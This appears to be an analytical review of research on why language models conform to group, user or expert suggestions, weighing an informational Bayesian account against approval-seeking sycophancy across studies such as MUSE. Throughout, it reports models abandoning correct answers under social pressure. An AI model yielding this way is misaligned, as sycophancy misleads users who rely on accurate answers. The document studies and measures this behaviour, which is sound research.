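Groups in conformity experiments often have four to nine members, so their answers can give a model good reason to abandon even an answer it holds with 99% confidence. Yielding despite high confidence therefore does not by itself show that the model conformed for reasons other than accuracy.

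With four options, the case for yielding can be even stronger. If people who err choose evenly among the three wrong options, several of them are unlikely to choose the same one. Each person who chooses B and is right 70% of the time then shifts the log odds from A toward B by ln 7, or 1.95, and three such people outweigh 99% confidence in A. However, real mistakes tend to cluster on the most tempting wrong option, so this calculation overstates the evidence.

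A model's probabilities may also exaggerate how often it is right. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, tested this in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, using 40,000 two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. The model's confidence best matched its accuracy when they divided the scores behind its probabilities by 3.3. This also divides the log-odds by 3.3, so an apparent confidence of 99% falls to about 80%. If two people who are each right 70% of the time both choose the other option, their answers should outweigh that 80% confidence.

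### When agreement counts for less

All of this assumes that each person answered independently. Even a modest chance that they copied one another weakens the evidence a great deal. Let *c* be the probability that everyone copied the first person, and suppose that otherwise they all answered independently. A unanimous group then multiplies the odds of B by

[c·q + (1 − c)·qⁿ] / [c·(1 − q) + (1 − c)·(1 − q)ⁿ]

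If six people who are each right 70% of the time independently gave the same answer, their agreement would multiply the odds that the answer is correct by about 161. If there were a 20% chance that they had all copied one person, it would multiply the odds by only about 3.9.

Adding people doesn't strengthen the evidence much either. With the same 20% chance of copying, the evidence is strongest at three people, whose agreement multiplies the odds by about 5.1, and weakens as the group grows. Independent people who are right 70% of the time seldom all agree, so unanimity in a large group suggests copying. Under these assumptions, a model that is more than about 84% confident should never switch, however many people disagree with it.

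People can also make the same mistake without copying one another, for example when one of the possible answers is a popular misconception. On such a question q may be below 0.5, in which case ln(q/(1 − q)) is negative and a vote for B is evidence for A.

The formula is also consistent with Deutsch and Gerard's point that others' answers are poor evidence on a task that is hard for everybody. Difficulty lowers the model's m, but it also brings q closer to 0.5, where each answer provides almost no evidence. A model that optimized only for accuracy would therefore not always conform more on harder questions. It would if difficulty reduced its own confidence more than its estimate of everyone else's accuracy.

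Most conformity prompts report what the participants chose, but not how often those people are right or whether they conferred. A high enough guess at q can then justify almost any amount of yielding, which makes the informational account hard to refute with these experiments.

### Why the link with uncertainty fits every explanation

The group affects the outcome only by subtracting an amount, the push, from m. The model switches when the push is larger than m, so the least confident answers switch first whatever causes the push, even if the cause is a trained habit of agreeing. The main objection to the informational account is therefore that rival accounts also predict its best-known evidence, the link between uncertainty and yielding.

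*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) shows how a reward for agreement would shift a model towards a suggested answer by a constant amount. Developers commonly train a model to maximise a reward minus a penalty for departing from the original model. If the model earns an extra reward R for choosing a suggested answer, and the penalty has weight β, the ideal result of training adds R/β to that answer's log-odds, however confident the model was. The comparison with Bayes' rule is imperfect because training can also change how the model answers when nobody suggests anything.

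Guo and colleagues then measured the push in three small models with 2 to 3 billion parameters: Qwen 3.5 2B, Gemma 4 E2B and SmolLM3 3B. Each model answered 800 MMLU questions, with and without a sentence such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)". Other versions attributed the suggestion to the user's friend or dog. The researchers sampled 200 to 500 answers to each version of each question to estimate how likely the model was to choose each option after reasoning at length. The average push was roughly constant for options that the model would otherwise have chosen between 10% and 90% of the time.

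The professor had the most influence, but the friend had nearly the same effect, and so did the dog, which presumably knows nothing about exam questions. In Qwen and Gemma, the dog's opinion added at least 2 to the log-odds on average, enough to raise an option's probability from 50% to about 88%.

A better test of informational influence is whether the push depends on how reliable the other people are. We can write it as

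push = a + b · n · ln(q / (1 − q))

where *a* is the part that stays the same however reliable they are, and *b* measures how strongly the model responds to their reliability. If the model used the answers purely as evidence, and weighed them correctly, *a* would be 0 and *b* would be 1. A positive *a* means that something else is also pushing the answer, though it could be the wording of the prompt as easily as a tendency to seek approval.

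### Private clues against public advice

Zhong and colleagues' *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* estimates such weights for nine models. They adapted an experiment from behavioral economics in which people decide in turn, each seeing a private clue and the earlier decisions. The models played a clinician, a defense lawyer or a venture capital analyst, and chose between two outcomes that were equally likely at the start. In the medical scenario, for example, vomiting indicated appendicitis with a probability of 66.7%. The model also saw what its advisers, some human and some AI, had decided. It had to reason step by step, decide, and state a confidence between 50 and 100. Each model completed each scenario's 52 trials three times.

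The models generally followed the evidence. When it slightly favored one outcome, they chose that outcome in 85% to 94% of trials, depending on the scenario, and when it was stronger, they did so in at least 98.6%. Their stated confidence also rose with the strength of the evidence. In the medical scenario, it averaged 65.5% where Bayes' rule gives 67%, and 86.3% where the rule gives 89%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that informational influence underlies the models' behavior in all three scenarios.

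The table lists the weights they estimated, where 1 is the correct weight. The last two columns express these weights as the reliability that the models in effect assigned to each source.

| Scenario | Stated reliability | Weight of own clue | Weight of human advice | Reliability implied for own clue | Reliability implied for advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 0.81 | 1.55 | 54% | 58% |
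| Medical | 66.7% | 0.57 | 0.66 | 60% | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.85 | 0.71 | 67% | 65% |

Zhong and colleagues describe the high weight of advice in the legal scenario as a "normative-like" amplification that appears when uncertainty is high. This reverses the usual expectation that yielding for approval should be easiest to see on easy questions, where nobody needs the group's help. Their reading is coherent, since Deutsch and Gerard also thought that uncertainty makes people more open to normative influence, but there is little evidence for it.

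The excess is small. When the model's own clue conflicts with a single, equally reliable adviser, the model should be 50% confident in its own side. The estimated weights put it at about 46%, which is also the average confidence the models stated in such cases. The models chose their own side in only 40% of these trials, but a slight lean is enough to decide a forced choice. Weights are also very sensitive to small errors when the evidence is this weak. Rounding 55% up to 60% doubles a clue's weight, while rounding 70% up to 75% increases it by only about 30%.

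The implied reliabilities suggest a simpler explanation. As the advisers' stated reliability rose from 55% to 70%, the models treated them as if it had risen only from 58% to 65%. We would expect this if the models partly discounted the stated figures and relied on a general assumption that professional advisers are right perhaps 60% of the time. They would then give advice too much weight when the stated reliability is low and too little when it is high, without any change of motive. However, wording may also play a part, because each figure came with a different scenario. The legal scenario called the advisers experts, while the others called them clinicians and analysts.

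In the procedure that Zhong and colleagues describe, the advisers had no chance to approve or disapprove of the model's decision. The models also gave human and AI advisers almost the same weight, which would be a little surprising if their conformity came from a tendency to please people. Zhong and colleagues leave open whether the amplification comes from imitating human text or from training that rewards agreeable answers.

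Another problem is that the estimated weights probably depend on the models' stated confidence, since three repetitions of a trial are too few to estimate a probability from choices alone. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, finds that stated confidence reflects how committed a model is to an answer more than how likely the answer is to be right.

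### Changing the stated accuracy on the same questions

A test of whether a model responds to reliability is more convincing when the questions stay the same and only the stated accuracy changes. Guo and colleagues ran such a test with 200 four-option questions for each of two models. The prompt stated how often a predictor was right and that it otherwise chose at random among the wrong options, and then gave its prediction. The table compares the average change in the log-odds of the predicted option with the change that Bayes' rule requires.

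| Stated accuracy | Required by Bayes' rule | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −∞ | 1.72 | 2.00 |
| 5% | −1.85 | 1.52 | 2.53 |
| 25% (chance) | 0 | 1.59 | 2.70 |
| 50% | 1.10 | 1.61 | 2.89 |
| 75% | 2.20 | 1.68 | 3.30 |
| 95% | 4.04 | 1.91 | 3.99 |

Both models became more likely to choose the option named by a predictor that is never right, even though such a prediction rules that option out. Most of the shift toward the named option occurred regardless of the stated accuracy. At chance accuracy, the prediction carries no information, but *a* is still 1.6 for Gemma and 2.7 for Qwen. As the stated accuracy rose from 5% to 95%, the shift grew by only 7% of what Bayes' rule requires for Gemma and 25% for Qwen, so *b* is about 0.07 and 0.25.

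Qwen's push at 95% accuracy is almost exactly right, but only because a large constant push happens to offset a weak response to accuracy. A study that tested only a highly accurate source would have suggested that Qwen weighs evidence well.

When the professor thought the answer was *not* X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 in Qwen and 1.5 in Gemma, so the models were not simply drawn to any option the prompt mentioned. But they made little use of a percentage that implied the same thing. When the suggestion came from a "malicious actor" trying to mislead them, the log-odds still rose slightly, by about 0.44. These models are all very small, and larger ones may be better at using such information.

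Kumaran and colleagues tested larger models in a similar way. A model first answered a two-option latitude question. The researchers then showed it an answer from an invented second language model, along with that model's accuracy, and asked the question again. In the most relevant version, they hid the first answer by replacing it with "xx". They still knew how confident the model had been because they had measured its confidence during the first answer.

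Under Bayes' rule, the model should abandon its answer only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues looked for the confidence level at which Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in half the cases where the adviser disagreed.

| Adviser's stated accuracy | Threshold under Bayes' rule | Observed threshold | Push required | Push observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% | 0 | 1.2 |
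| 60% | 60% | 92% | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 70% | 96% | 0.8 | 3.2 |

An adviser that is right half the time on a two-option question gives no information, but it still reversed most answers that Gemma 3 12B had held with up to 77% confidence, which puts *a* at about 1.2. The adviser's influence then grew more than twice as fast as it should have as its accuracy rose, which puts *b* at about 2.3. The model responded strongly to reliability, as the informational account predicts, but it gave the adviser's answers too much weight at every level of accuracy that these thresholds cover.

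The true excess may be larger. According to the prompt, the adviser had trained on the same dataset as the model, which suggests that they would tend to make the same mistakes. The model was the more reliable of the two at these thresholds, so if they shared mistakes, it was even more likely to be right when they disagreed than if their errors were independent.

Kumaran and colleagues also compared the changes in the model's confidence with the changes Bayes' rule prescribes. Opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, and supporting advice 1.10 times as far. They conclude that models are especially sensitive to contradiction, but part of the difference may come from measuring confidence as a probability. If a model is 80% confident and its adviser is 80% accurate, agreement should raise its confidence to 94% and disagreement should lower it to 50%. A model that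 gave the advice twice its proper weight would end up at 98% or 20%. Its confidence would fall twice as far as it should but rise only 1.3 times as far, because confidence cannot exceed 100%.

When the model could see its own first answer, it changed that answer after opposing advice in 39.2% of cases, compared with 85.0% when the answer was hidden. Deutsch and Gerard's students similarly held on to answers they had written down. A model's own earlier answer adds no new evidence about a city's latitude, so a model that only weighed evidence should change its answer equally often in both conditions. GPT-4o and o1-preview, two OpenAI models from 2024, also kept their first answers more often when they could see them. Conformity rates from experiments that keep the first answer in the conversation are therefore not comparable with rates from those that remove it.

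### Whose answers count

Outside experiments, people seldom say how often they are right, so a model has to judge their reliability from who they are. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four models that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The models were Grok-3 Mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek V3.1. They answered 300 questions from each of three datasets, covering reading comprehension (BoolQ), reasoning (StrategyQA) and moral judgment (ETHICS). The researchers chose at random whether the group's answer was right, so experts were no more accurate than friends or other language models.

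When nine experts gave a wrong answer, the models gave the same answer on 36.5% of BoolQ questions, 39.0% of StrategyQA questions and 63.9% of ETHICS questions. When the wrong answer came from nine other language models, the rates were 16.0%, 15.5% and 38.7%. Friends had about the same influence as language models. These rates include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. The models got 10% to 12% of BoolQ questions wrong when alone, so the group probably didn't cause most of the 16.0%.

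Bajaj and Tiganj could read the probabilities of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. On BoolQ, its log-odds shifted towards a wrong answer by 7.97 when nine experts gave that answer, by 3.70 when nine language models did, and by 2.31 when nine friends did. If Llama treated the nine answers as independent, these shifts would be the right response to experts who are correct 71% of the time, language models 60% and friends 56%. None of these accuracies is unreasonably high, since the models scored about 88% on BoolQ by themselves and an expert with the passage at hand would probably be right at least 71% of the time.

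In a second experiment, one human and one language model gave opposite answers. The models changed their own answers on only 4% to 13% of questions. When the human was an expert, 81% to 95% of these changes were towards the human's answer, depending on the dataset, compared with 28% to 40% when the human was a friend of the user. If the changes came mainly from a tendency to please people, we might expect the friend to have more influence than another chatbot. Bajaj and Tiganj suggest that the models learned to treat expertise as strong evidence, or to defer to experts when a prompt mentions them. The experiments can't separate these two possibilities, because both would lead to much the same changes of answer.

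Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, make the broadest recent case for the informational account. They apply it to sycophancy, which many researchers attribute to a wish for the user's approval. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They kept questions that a model answered correctly alone, then added a claim supporting the wrong option that another model had found most plausible.

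The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy of its source rose. Credible sources, such as experts and reference works, persuaded them far more often than the user did. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually sided with the source. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference. Shapira and colleagues claim only that models respond to how well supported a claim appears to be, not that they follow Bayes' rule.

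They also found that models that resist the user's suggestions tend to resist everyone else's too. On a set of questions where half the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 is less sycophantic by this measure, but it also ignores many corrections it should accept.

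To test whether the two behaviors share a cause inside the model, the researchers looked for the weights (the numbers set by training) that most supported sycophantic answers in two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Setting 1,000 of these weights to zero, out of billions, made the models less sycophantic and hardly affected their general abilities, but it also made them less responsive to reliable sources, even when those sources were right. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. Two searches for sycophancy with different random samples shared 70% to 85%, so the overlap is substantial but far from complete.

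This is good evidence that deferring to a user and learning from a source rely on some of the same mechanisms. It is weaker evidence of how those mechanisms came to give unsupported claims so much weight, because training that rewards agreement could have strengthened a general readiness to accept whatever the prompt asserts. The informational account also fits poorly with Shapira and colleagues' finding that the models adopted an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, although the prompt gave no reason to think that the user knew more.

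## The view that yielding despite certainty is a separate, approval-driven mechanism

In experiments, models usually yield less on questions they are sure about, but they still yield sometimes. Uncertainty alone wouldn't explain this, so some researchers conclude that models also have a separate tendency to agree, learned from training that rewards human approval. *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, by a team from Vanderbilt University and Intuit, states this view most directly. In its experiments, the pressure comes from a user who suggests another answer rather than from a group, but the reasoning would apply to both.

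### How MUSE sorts certain answers from uncertain ones

The researchers call their method MUSE, for Measuring Uncertainty in Sycophancy Evaluation. They first measure how uncertain a model is before anyone suggests an answer. They show it a multiple-choice question with ten options, sample its answer 100 times at a temperature of 1, and compute the entropy of those answers. For GPT-5.4, the only commercial model they tested, they took 50 samples and used 300 questions from each dataset to save money.

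They then cut the question down to four options, the correct one and three randomly chosen wrong ones, and the model picks one. The user writes "Consider this alternative option", names another randomly chosen wrong option, and tells the model to re-evaluate the question and choose between its original answer and the new one. A switch always ends in a wrong answer, but the original answer may also have been wrong, because the researchers kept questions that the model first got wrong. They argue that a model can't tell which of its answers are right, so correctness should not determine which answers are included.

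The other six are open, instruction-tuned models with 24 to 70 billion parameters. The diagnosis (921 questions) and treatment (631) datasets come from MedXPertQA, a benchmark of expert-level medical questions. The economics (844) and business (789) datasets come from MMLU-Pro. Each table cell gives a model's switch rate, in percent, first on zero-entropy questions and then on all other questions.

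| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment | Economics | Business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.2 24B | 37.1 / 50.5 | 32.2 / 43.1 | 13.5 / 40.9 | 22.8 / 33.6 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.9 / 53.2 | 26.2 / 32.0 | 11.8 / 29.1 | 14.1 / 17.4 |
| Granite 4.1 30B | 25.2 / 25.4 | 23.2 / 32.5 | 7.4 / 21.4 | 7.4 / 8.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 48.9 / 67.2 | 45.0 / 56.4 | 20.0 / 60.6 | 40.4 / 61.3 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 10.4 / 14.8 | 10.9 / 11.0 | 5.6 / 12.4 | 4.9 / 4.6 |
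| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.9 / 48.2 | 24.3 / 54.5 | 7.0 / 77.2 | 10.0 / 53.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 16.6 / 18.1 | 9.8 / 16.3 | 5.5 / 21.9 | 13.9 / 29.9 |
| Average | 29.0 / 39.6 | 24.5 / 35.1 | 10.1 / 37.6 | 16.2 / 29.9 |

Models switched more often on uncertain questions in 27 of the 28 comparisons, but the size of the difference varies widely. Llama's switch rate in economics rose from 7.0% to 77.2%, while Olmo's rate in business did not rise. Some of the largest increases come from few questions. Llama's overall switch rate in economics was 9.9%, which implies that it was uncertain on only about 4% of the questions, or roughly 35 of them.

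The differences between models suggest that something besides uncertainty matters. Gemma was one of the most certain models, giving the same answer every time on about 90% of questions in some datasets, but it switched on 39.9% of its zero-entropy diagnosis questions. Olmo was among the least certain and had some of the lowest switch rates. But entropy may not be comparable between models, because training can make a model's answers more uniform without making it better informed.

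### From certainty to approval

*It's Not Always Sycophancy* infers two mechanisms from these results. The researchers argue that if sycophancy were the only cause of switching, a model would switch equally often however uncertain it was. Since switching rises with uncertainty, uncertainty must contribute. It can't contribute at zero entropy, so any switching that remains there must come from the pressure of the conversation. They call that remainder "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to training on human feedback. In Deutsch and Gerard's terms, they treat it as normative influence and the switching that grows with uncertainty as informational influence.

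The first step fails because a constant bias towards the suggested answer, such as a trained habit of agreeing, would also make conformity rise with uncertainty. Only the cases where models switched answers at zero entropy could then separate the two mechanisms.

A little over two thirds of GPT-5.4's switches in economics, or about 15 out of 21, happened on zero-entropy questions, to which it had given the same answer 50 times. It was uncertain on about 10% of the economics questions, so its overall switch rate there is 0.9 × 5.5% + 0.1 × 21.9%, or about 7.1%. The zero-entropy questions contribute 5.0 of those 7.1 percentage points. The share for Llama in economics is almost the same, despite its jump to 77.2% on uncertain questions, because it was so rarely uncertain. In business, where GPT-5.4 was uncertain much more often, its share falls to about 40%.

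Leaving out the uncertain questions lowers the average switch rate across the seven models only from 31.3% to 29.0% in diagnosis, from 26.6% to 24.5% in treatment, from 12.6% to 10.1% in economics and from 19.2% to 16.2% in business. The researchers conclude from this that other studies overestimate sycophancy. By their definition that is true, but the overestimate is small, and most of the yielding they observed still counts as sycophancy. Both conclusions depend on whether a switch at zero entropy shows a tendency to seek approval.

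### A suggestion that nobody endorses

In the main experiment, the user never expresses a view. The prompt introduces a new option and asks for a decision. If sycophancy means agreeing with a user's stated or implied view, there may be nothing here for the model to agree with. The model might instead treat the request to re-evaluate as a hint that its first answer was wrong, which would be a weak form of informational influence.

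The best reply is that people who bring up an alternative usually favor it. A model trained on conversations with users could well have learned this, and could have learned that agreeing with them gets better ratings. Even a neutrally worded mention of an answer would then imply that the user favors it. This is plausible, but it makes the approval account harder to test, since almost any mention of an answer could count as pressure.

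*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separates the effect of mentioning an answer from the effect of expressing disagreement. Several open models answered short factual questions, and the user then asked again, agreed, objected, or supplied another answer. When the user asked again or agreed, the models almost never corrected a wrong answer. They often did when the user supplied the correct answer, whether or not the user also said that the model was wrong. Objecting without offering an alternative made answers unstable but did not correct errors. The neutral MUSE prompt therefore includes a specific answer, which accounted for nearly all of the correction in Tran's experiments, and omits disagreement, which contributed little.

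The Vanderbilt team used its own questions to test the effect of wording. In an assertive version, the user wrote "I believe the correct answer is" followed by the new option. In an expert version, the user said that an attending physician or a panel of senior economists had just reviewed the question and suggested the new option. Switching was generally more common in the assertive version than in the neutral one, and more common still in the expert version, including at zero entropy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* treats this pattern as a trained vulnerability to authority.

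The increase from the neutral to the assertive version fits the approval account fairly well. The user now states a view, so the model can please them by agreeing, although the statement is also slightly better evidence than a bare option. The further increase with experts is harder for the account to explain. The panel of economists is a third party that will never see the model's reply, and the wording mainly adds a reason to think the suggestion is right. If credibility raises switching at zero entropy, at least part of what the team calls pure sycophancy is a response to evidence.

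A defender of this view could answer that deference to authority is also partly normative, since people often obey experts to avoid looking foolish or insubordinate. The comparison between wordings can't rule this out. But if avoiding disapproval were the main cause, hiding the answer from the user should have reduced the effect, and it made little difference in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues.

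### More plausible suggestions

The merit of the suggestion also affects switching at zero entropy. The team ranked each question's nine wrong options by how often the model had chosen them in the initial samples. In one version of the test, they held back the most-chosen wrong option and later suggested it. In another, they did the same with the least-chosen one. Models switched more to the most-chosen option, even when they had appeared completely certain.

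The constant push also explains why the quality of a suggestion would matter even if a model switched only to please, which might otherwise seem a little strange. Whether a push succeeds depends on how far the model's answer leads the option the user suggests. Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of about 99%. A wrong option with a probability of 1% trails it by 4.6 in log-odds, while an option with a probability of one in a million trails by 13.8. A sample of 100 answers may well contain neither option, but a push of 6 would make the model switch to the first and not the second, whether the push came from evidence or from a habit of agreeing.

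So we can't use the effect of plausibility to determine which motive leads the model to yield. The effect suggests that zero-entropy answers differ in how easily an alternative can displace them, and that the filter has not removed all the uncertainty it was supposed to remove.

The design of this test also has a problem. When a model always answers a question correctly, it has never chosen any of the nine wrong options, so they are all tied and the ranking carries no information. At zero entropy, the ranking is informative only when the model always gives the same wrong answer, which is then the most-chosen wrong option. The researchers remove that answer from the first four options and then suggest it. A model that switches to it is returning to the answer it gave 100 times out of 100 on its own, which is neither sycophancy nor conformity.

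This assumes that the entropy covers all ten options, as the paper describes. The team also plots separate entropies for the reduced sets of options, so it may have used those to measure certainty in this test. The problem would remain, because a model can look certain among four options just because the answer it would otherwise choose is missing.

A milder version of the problem affects the main experiment. If a model consistently picks the same wrong answer from the ten options, that answer has a three in nine chance of being among the first wrong options, a one in nine chance of being the new suggestion, and a five in nine chance of not appearing. In the last two cases, which together make up six in nine, the model's first choice is a substitute for the answer it was certain about, and nobody has measured how certain it is of the substitute. If half the zero-entropy answers in a dataset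 were wrong, this would affect a third of the zero-entropy questions.

That may partly explain why models switched much more often at zero entropy on the expert-level medical questions (29.0% and 24.5%) than in economics (10.1%). It can't explain the switches on questions where the model was consistently right. The team could check how much it matters by keeping only the questions where a model's first choice among four options matches the answer it always gave when it had ten options.

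### What identical answers can hide

Even without these complications, identical answers are an imperfect sign of certainty. GPT-5.4's 50 identical answers to a question are consistent with a model that gives that answer only about 94% of the time. At 94% confidence, Bayes' rule would favor the answer of a single adviser who is right 95% of the time over the model's own, so GPT-5.4 could have had good reason to follow an expert on some of its zero-entropy questions.

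The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and many business and economics questions require calculation. A model that can't do the calculation in one step may still guess the same option every time, because it looks like a typical correct answer or, if the options always appear in the same order, because of its letter. The invitation to re-evaluate might then expose how little supported the guess, although the model still couldn't write out any working.

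In *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025), Tan, Sun and colleagues measured how often nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, made consistent errors on science and general trivia questions. They called an error consistent if the model repeated the same incorrect answer, in meaning if not in wording, in 15 further samples. Inconsistent errors were much rarer in larger models, but consistent errors were about as common or slightly more common, so they made up a larger share of all errors.

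Tan and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes answers more uniform. With two options, this doubles the log-odds, so a model that gives an answer 90% of the time at a temperature of 1 would give it almost 99% of the time at 0.5. It would produce 15 identical answers in a row about five times out of six. Some of the errors that look perfectly consistent in this study would probably vary somewhat in MUSE.

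Tan and colleagues then tested how well different measures of uncertainty identify wrong answers. They scored each measure by the chance that it rates a random wrong answer as less certain than a random right one, where 50% is no better than guessing. The entropy of the answers' meanings scored between 82% and 92% for inconsistent errors, but between 36% and 54% for consistent ones. Entropy was bound to do badly on the consistent errors because the researchers had selected them for their consistency. But small classifiers trained on the models' internal activity scored between 75% and 86% on consistent errors from the dataset they had been trained on. The internal activity therefore distinguished many of these errors from correct answers, even though the sampled answers did not.

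The errors also tended to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong. Another party's disagreement is therefore useful on exactly those questions where a model's own answers give no sign of a mistake. To be as accurate as possible, a model should stay somewhat open to correction even when it always gives the same answer.

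Tran found that a model can persist in an answer and still give it up easily. Qwen2.5-7B gave 81 wrong trivia answers that stayed wrong when the user asked again. Repeating the question up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new conversation corrected none. But when the user stated the correct answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, depending on the phrasing. When Tran let the model abstain, it did so on 94% of the errors, compared with 62% of the answers that had stayed correct. It abstained far too often, but the difference suggests that it was uncertain about the errors even though its repeated answers did not show this.

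All of these examples concern wrong answers, but Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Illusions of Confidence?* that consistently correct answers are often vulnerable too. They took 995 questions that a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 had answered correctly in all 30 samples, and added misleading context, such as peers who agreed on a different answer. Accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%.

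Xu and colleagues suspected that the model knew some of these facts only in isolation. One question was which Brazilian was a vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. A model might reliably answer Marcelo Viana while knowing almost nothing else about him, and would then have little reason to reject another Brazilian mathematician. To test this, they built a set of 2,000 main questions, each with about eight related ones, and scored a model's knowledge of a fact by multiplying its success rate on the main question by the geometric mean of its success rates on the related questions.

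They applied this score to four models, again using only questions that each model had always answered correctly. Under pressure from simulated peers, accuracy fell by 23 to 29 percentage points on roughly the lowest-scoring third of questions, and by 11 to 19 points on the highest-scoring third. All these answers had zero entropy by the standard of MUSE, though Xu and colleagues took fewer samples and used a lower temperature. This certainty is much like the "unquestionability" that Asch proposed for his lines. Models keep some answers under pressure more often than others that looked equally certain beforehand, and in this case the difference depends on what else the model knows.

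Even the best-supported third of answers lost 11 to 19 points, however, so better measures of knowledge have reduced the yielding that looks unexplained but so far have not eliminated it. The pattern also extends beyond small open models. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 240 short moral stories, asking whether the narrator's action was wrong. Unlike MUSE, it replayed each conversation both with the user's objection and with only that line deleted, to subtract the changes of answer that would have happened anyway.

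When the user expressed a fairly confident opposing opinion, Claude Sonnet 5 changed its verdict 17.5 percentage points more often than in the control, even on stories where its first 21 answers had all agreed. Most stories were of this kind, so they accounted for about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions influenced most. Opinions didn't influence Claude Opus 5 even when it was uncertain. Huang and Zhang point out that a model could give 21 identical answers and still give the other answer up to 13% of the time, and a moral verdict isn't a known fact. Still, their control makes it hard to dismiss yielding after 21 identical answers as random variation.

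### Measuring confidence after the suggestion

One of MUSE's strengths is that it measures uncertainty before the user suggests anything. In *Accounting for Sycophancy in Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Sicilia, Inan and Alikhani (2024) studied the effect of measuring it afterwards. They gave open models suggestions that were always wrong, always right or a mixture, and estimated how likely each final answer was to be correct from either the model's stated confidence or the probability it gave to its answer. Wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by 7 to 20 percentage points on factual and reasoning questions, and by 21 to 45 points when the models forecast how a conversation would turn out.

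Even so, the confidence estimates became more accurate or stayed about the same in most conditions. Sicilia and colleagues measured their accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better.

The Brier score improves because the model is so consistently wrong after wrong suggestions, as Sicilia and colleagues also explain. The improvement therefore does not show that the models could detect when a suggestion had misled them. With wrong suggestions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy at forecasting fell from 62% to 17%. Without any information about individual answers, estimating a 62% chance of being correct for each one before the suggestions would give a Brier score of 0.24, and estimating 17% for each afterwards would give 0.14. Sicilia and colleagues had refitted their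 estimates to each mixture of suggestions, so the estimates could take the consistent errors into account.

The estimates did get slightly worse in forecasting when users said they were only about 20% sure and were right about 20% of the time. What the user says can therefore change both the answer and how well a confidence estimate works. Tran found that as the user kept talking, Qwen2.5-7B's stated confidence fell even when its accuracy was flat or rising, while the probability it gave to its own wording often rose. A study that used stated confidence at that point to decide which switches were uncertain could therefore reach the opposite conclusion from one that used the probability.

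### One mechanism or two

Some evidence that separate mechanisms produce switching despite certainty and switching due to uncertainty is that some factors seem to affect one without the other. On economics questions, the Vanderbilt team reports that expert wording made Mistral and Qwen switch more at zero entropy without changing how much switching increased with uncertainty. In GPT-5.4, expert wording changed only how much switching increased with uncertainty, and in Olmo it changed both.

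Expert wording can have the same effect on two models and still appear to affect them differently, because they start from different switching rates. Suppose it adds 1 to the log-odds of switching on every question, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. In economics, GPT-5.4's rates would rise from 5.5% to 14% at zero entropy and from 21.9% to 43% above it, widening the gap between certain and uncertain questions. Qwen's rates would rise from 20.0% to about 40% and from 60.6% to about 81%, leaving the gap nearly unchanged. GPT-5.4 would seem to respond more strongly to uncertainty, while Qwen would seem to have a higher baseline of sycophancy.

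A better test would track the switch rate as the model's confidence approaches 100%. The rate should level off above zero if a separate mechanism operates regardless of certainty, but keep falling towards zero if there is only one push of limited size. Sampled answers can't easily distinguish these cases, because they are identical at all very high levels of confidence. Researchers could instead use the model's answer probabilities, which they can read directly for the six open models in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*.

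Approval-seeking, if it exists, is also probably not a single tendency that varies in strength between models. Huang and Zhang compared users who asserted the opposite verdict with users who merely disputed the model's answer. Because only two verdicts were possible, both implied the same alternative. Models that yielded more to one kind of assertion tended to yield more to the others (an average rank correlation of 0.82), and the same was true of disputes (0.88). But the average correlation between assertions and disputes was −0.01. GPT-5 mini moved by 38.1 percentage points when the user gave a fairly confident opinion and by 4.7 when the user expressed mild doubt, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13.1 and 21.7 points respectively. The two rankings were more similar when the models had to answer yes or no, so the answer format explains some of the difference. Still, a general wish to avoid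 the user's disapproval should have made the same models yield in both situations.

The claim that this tendency comes from training on human feedback needs a different kind of evidence. MUSE tested only instruction-tuned models, and the team acknowledges that it can't separate the effect of that training without comparing them with base models. Defining sycophancy as switching at zero entropy doesn't show that human feedback causes it, since a model could switch there for reasons that predate that feedback. In Zhu and colleagues' group experiments, the base models conformed more than the instruction-tuned ones. The base models may have conformed for a different reason, such as continuing a pattern in the text, but an instruction-tuned model could have kept some of that habit.

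## The view that repetition and wording explain the yielding without either motive

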